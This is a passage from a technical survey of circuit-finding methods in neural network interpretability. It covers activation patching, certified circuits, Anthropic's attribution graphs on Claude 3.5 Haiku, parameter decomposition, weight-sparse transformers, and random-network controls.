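Even networks that learn modular addition are not fully understood. According to the universal-algorithm paper, a one-layer network without trainable input representations learns about n/2 frequencies for modulus n, and adding them reduces the number to a handful. The paper leaves unexplained why this happens and how many neurons each frequency needs.

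## Circuits extracted from current vision and language models

In large vision and language models, researchers usually choose one behaviour, such as recognising zebras, and look for the part of the network that produces it. Programs now do much of the searching that Olah's team did by hand.

### Activation patching

Much of this work is on transformers. In a transformer, every attention head and block of neurons adds its output to a running total, so the input to a later part is a sum of contributions from earlier ones. Each contribution counts as an edge between two parts, and an experimenter can change one edge while leaving the others alone.

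Activation patching does this by mixing two runs of the network. The experimenter needs a "clean" image, say of a zebra, and a "corrupted" copy with the zebra painted out. The network processes both, and the experimenter records every contribution. In a third run, the edges in the proposed circuit carry their clean values and all other edges carry their corrupted ones:

```
input to v = Σ(u) [ i(u,v) · r_u(clean) + (1 − i(u,v)) · r_u(corrupted) ]
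```

Here r_u is the contribution of part u, and i(u,v) is 1 if the edge from u to v belongs to the circuit and 0 if it doesn't. The table shows a made-up part that has three incoming edges and whose total input is the evidence for a zebra.

| Incoming edge | Clean | Corrupted | Total after corrupting this edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| stripes | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| legs | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| grass | 1 | 1 | 10 |
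| all three | 10 | 4 | 4 |

Corrupting the grass edge changes nothing because the grass is in both images, but setting that edge to zero would lower the total to 9. Patching therefore finds what distinguishes the zebra from its surroundings, and the result depends on the choice of corrupted image. Hu and colleagues note that the result can also depend on how the experimenter measures the effect.

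### Automated search, faithfulness and completeness

Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated this search for language models in 2023. Their program starts with every edge in the circuit and corrupts them one at a time. If corrupting an edge changes the output by less than a chosen threshold, the program leaves it corrupted while testing the rest. Otherwise, it restores the edge before moving on. With a threshold of 2, the program would drop the grass and the legs and keep the stripes, and the remaining circuit would give 6 + 2 + 1 = 9 instead of 10.

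A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the behaviour by itself. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, write this as

```
M(whole network) − M(circuit) ≤ ε
```

where M is a score such as accuracy and ε is the largest loss that the researcher will accept. M should not be the same quantity that the search used to choose the edges.

A circuit must also be complete, meaning that it contains everything the network uses for the behaviour, including backups. Suppose a part outputs the larger of two inputs, A and B, and both are 5 for the clean image and 0 for the corrupted one. When the program corrupts A, the output doesn't change, so the program drops A. When it then corrupts B as well, the output falls to 0, so the program keeps B. The circuit is faithful but incomplete, and if the program had started with B, it would have kept A instead.

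Kevin Wang and colleagues, who traced a circuit in GPT-2 in 2022, tested for this by removing the same parts from the circuit and from the whole network. If a circuit is complete, the two results stay close no matter which of its parts are removed. In this example, removing B leaves the circuit with an output of 0 and the whole network with an output of 5.

### Circuits in vision transformers

Żukowska and colleagues adapted the search to two vision transformers: ViT-B, which classifies ImageNet photographs, and OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. For each category, they used 128 photographs that the network classified correctly. To make the corrupted copies, they cut out the object and filled the gap with plausible background. The number of edges grows with the square of the number of attention heads, so they treated all the heads in a layer as sharing one input, which reduced the number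 of edges about twelvefold.

In ViT-B, circuits with fewer than 10% of the edges classified images of their own category almost perfectly. The best of the faster methods, which estimates each edge's effect from gradients, needed about ten times as many edges for similar accuracy. The circuits for two breeds of corgi shared many edges, and the circuit for revolvers overlapped most with those for rifles.

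When the researchers repeated the search with other photographs of the same category, they got a somewhat different circuit. The overlap, measured as the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either circuit, was 0.6 to 0.8, so two circuits of 100 edges each would share between 75 and 89. Żukowska and colleagues attribute the differences to redundancy in the network, as in the example with A and B.

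Researchers have also used circuits to defend OpenCLIP against typographic attacks, in which someone writes a misleading word on a picture. They found the circuit that carries the written word's influence and subtracted the corresponding direction from the activity along that circuit. For large text, the attack's success rate fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Using random circuits of the same size did not have this effect.

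The edit succeeded and had a good control. But the circuit's edges connect whole attention heads and blocks of neurons, and each block in ViT-B has 3,072 neurons. The circuit shows which blocks pass on information about corgis, but not what any of them computes. It is much coarser than the account of the curve detectors, and nobody could rebuild the network's corgi recognition from it.

### Circuits with a stability guarantee

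If a circuit changes with the photographs used to find it, some of its parts may reflect those particular photographs. To exclude such parts, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, delete each photograph with probability 0.6, run an existing circuit-finding method on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. The certified circuit contains only the neurons that appear in more than 95% of the resulting circuits.

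The guarantee comes from a counting argument. Suppose someone replaces one photograph. About 60% of the random selections leave that photograph out anyway, so the replacement can't affect them. A neuron's share of the votes can fall by at most 40 percentage points, from 95% to 55%, which is still a majority. In general, the number of changes that the guarantee covers is

```
r = ⌊ log(1.5 − τ) / log p ⌋
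```

where τ is the required share of votes and p is the probability of deletion. For τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the fraction is 1.17 and r = 1, so the guarantee covers a single added, removed or replaced photograph. Covering five at the same τ would require p to be about 0.89, which leaves the circuit finder with only a ninth of the photographs. Larger radii are therefore practical mainly with large sets of examples.

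The next table gives results for ResNet-101, a convolutional network. The figures in brackets are the share of neurons in the circuit. ImageNet-C contains artificially degraded photographs, and ImageNet-A contains photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong.

| Test images | Whole network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% (70%) | 95% (34%) |
| ImageNet-C | 57% | 72% (70%) | 92% (42%) |
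| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% (40%) | 94% (34%) |

The circuits' higher accuracy, which Anani and colleagues present as an advantage, is also a problem. The definition of faithfulness only penalises a circuit for doing worse than the network, but a circuit that is right 94% of the time where the network is right 7% of the time is plainly not reproducing the network's behaviour. Each circuit was also tested only on images of its own category, so one that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. Much of the gain probably comes from removing neurons that support other categories.

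In the circuit for digital watches, the certified neurons responded to dials and watch faces, while many of the discarded ones responded to hands and wrists. If ResNet-101 recognises watches partly by wrists, discarding those neurons makes the circuit a less accurate description of the model, even though it describes watches better.

The results for GPT-2 Small are easier to interpret. On a simple task of comparing years, the whole model and both kinds of circuit scored 100%, and certification reduced the circuit from 4% of the model's edges to 1%. Finding the certified circuit took only about 2.4 times as long as an ordinary search.

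### Circuit tracing in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trace circuits with much finer units in *Circuit Tracing*. They train a cross-layer transcoder, whose features replace a language model's neurons. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to every later one.

To study one prompt, they hold the attention patterns fixed and add a correction wherever the features get the neurons' output wrong. The input to each feature is then a simple sum:

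```
input to feature t = Σ(s)  a(s) · w(s,t)
```

where a(s) is the activity of an earlier feature s and w(s,t) is the strength of its connection to t. (The sum also includes the corrections and the words of the prompt.) Drawing the terms as arrows gives an "attribution graph". The full graph can have millions of arrows, so a program prunes it to about a tenth of its nodes, at the cost of about 20% of the behaviour explained.

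In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small production model. When asked to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas excite features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". The graph also includes a shortcut that bypasses Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate step of identifying the state.

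The team roughly estimated that the method gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, it captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

The corrections make the graph's output match the model's exactly, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right. Without corrections, the best transcoder for a smaller 18-layer model chose the same next word or word fragment as that model in only half the test cases. Ameisen and colleagues also changed features in both the graph and the model and compared the effects. The effects were fairly similar one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

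Fixing the attention patterns also leaves out how the model computes them. If "Aunt Sally" appears in a text and "Aunt" appears again later, the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier word "Sally", but it can't show why the model attended to that word. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to include this computation.

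Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested circuit tracing on the year-comparison task in GPT-2 Small, where earlier researchers had identified neurons that perform much of the computation. Given a war that began in 1711, the model has to predict a later year for its end. The transcoder found relevant features, but some behaved differently from the known neurons. Those neurons promote years after the prompt's starting year, while one leading feature promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even when the starting year ended in 90. The transcoder may have divided up the computation differently from GPT-2.

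### Decomposing the weights

Transcoder features are part of a second network, so an explanation in terms of them may not describe the original weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, break up the weights themselves. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one pattern from the input and writes one pattern to the output. Here is a small example:

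```
2   0       1  −1       1  1
1  −1   =   1  −1   +   0  0
```

The first piece uses the difference between two inputs, and the second uses their sum. We could remove the first piece without changing the output for the input (5, 5), and the second without changing the output for (5, −5).

The method looks for pieces of which only a few are needed for each input. A second network estimates how important each piece is for a given input, as a number g between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies each piece by a factor between g and 1 and penalises any change in the model's output. Some factors are random, and gradient ascent chooses others to change the output as much as possible. Testing many combinations matters because pieces can cancel out. If two pieces contribute +5 and −5, removing both would make them look unnecessary, but removing only one shows that the model uses them.

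Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They found about 10,000 active pieces, but on average only 205 mattered at each position in a text. The pieces also cover attention, which circuit tracing originally left out. For example, two of them together detect "it" followed by a form of "to be". As a proof of concept, the researchers edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

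The main measured drawback is lower accuracy. The original model had a loss of 2.71 on new text, and all the pieces together had 2.72. With only the important pieces, the loss was between 2.94 and 3.02, which the original model had reached after 8% to 12% of its training. The pieces are also less separable than they were meant to be. A search for the most damaging combination of supposedly unimportant pieces made the model's predictions diverge from the original's. The KL divergence, a standard measure of this difference, was 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160.

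*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) explains that the first version of this approach had memory problems because every component was as large as the whole network. In the newer version, one component of a 768×3,072 matrix needs only 3,840 numbers (768 + 3,072) instead of about 2.4 million. But even this small model has thousands of components to interpret.

### Training with most weights fixed at zero

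At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025) trained language models to have few connections, instead of untangling a finished network. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

The models were trained on Python code and tested on 20 simple tasks. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that could still perform it when every other part of the model was fixed at its average output. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. Removing a circuit also greatly reduced performance on its task.

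One task is to close quoted text with the matching quotation mark. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal from that position. People can follow this algorithm from the weights, as they can with a curve detector.

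A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and compares the average with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.2. A nested list with two opening brackets in eight tokens gives an average of 0.25, and the model correctly predicts two closing brackets. If the same list is 40 tokens long, the average falls to 0.05 and the model should wrongly predict only one. Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and confirmed it in the whole model, so their account of the circuit passes the prediction test. Ordinary models of similar ability had the same weakness.

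*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. Explaining each circuit took a researcher about a day, even though the team had chosen circuits that looked simple. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models to match the most capable ordinary ones. They have also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with a learned translation between their activations. In preliminary results, when they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became more likely to choose the other mark.

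### Random networks as a control

A method that explains what a network has learned should give a different result for a network that has learned nothing. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues applied this test to saliency maps, pictures that highlight the pixels supposedly responsible for a classifier's answer. Some types of map hardly changed when they replaced the weights in the later layers with random numbers. These maps also looked much like the output of an ordinary edge detector, which doesn't use the classifier at all. People had found them convincing partly because an object's outlines seem like a sensible explanation for recognising it.

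Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They took Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and replaced their weights with random numbers of the same average and spread. They then trained autoencoders on the original and random models. A language model described a sample of the features, then had to use each description to recognise where the feature was active.

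In the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were similar. Scores were near chance only in a further control that gave every occurrence of a word a new random code. A random network turns the same word into similar activity each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for the word "cat" without the network having learned anything about cats.

The usual scores did not capture one difference between the features in random and trained networks. In random networks, each feature tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider variety. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is 0 bits for a feature that responds to one token and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. A good description score alone can't show that a feature reflects something the network learned, though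 their result doesn't show that the features in trained networks are meaningless.

### What counts as evidence

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. The bracket circuit meets the first standard for one narrow task. The defence against typographic attacks meets only the second, because it works without anyone knowing what the blocks in the circuit compute.

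Hu and colleagues argue that, beyond finding a useful intervention, researchers should establish what a part does and how the parts depend on one another. They should also treat the choice of unit (neuron, feature or circuit) as a hypothesis. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that an algorithm can stay much the same while the components that carry it out change. If so, a vision transformer could use a stable algorithm even though repeated circuit searches give results that overlap imperfectly, but a list of circuit edges isn't enough to identify such an algorithm.

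Researchers disagree about whether to aim for a complete account of how a network works. *Understanding AI from the Inside* distinguishes an "ambitious" approach, which seeks complete mechanistic understanding, from a "pragmatic" one, which judges methods by their performance on practical tasks. It also questions whether current methods can address the safety problems that behavioural tests miss. Sharkey and colleagues argue that reverse engineering is necessary because networks may solve problems using concepts that people don't have, as the addition network did.

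Others doubt that the aim is realistic. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott titled their May 2025 commentary *The misguided quest for mechanistic AI interpretability* (cited in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, 2026). Gao and colleagues want complete explanations but accept that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". Cammarata is more hopeful about larger models. So far, the most complete circuits come from small or specially trained models, while accounts of larger ones cover selected behaviours and leave much of the computation unexplained.
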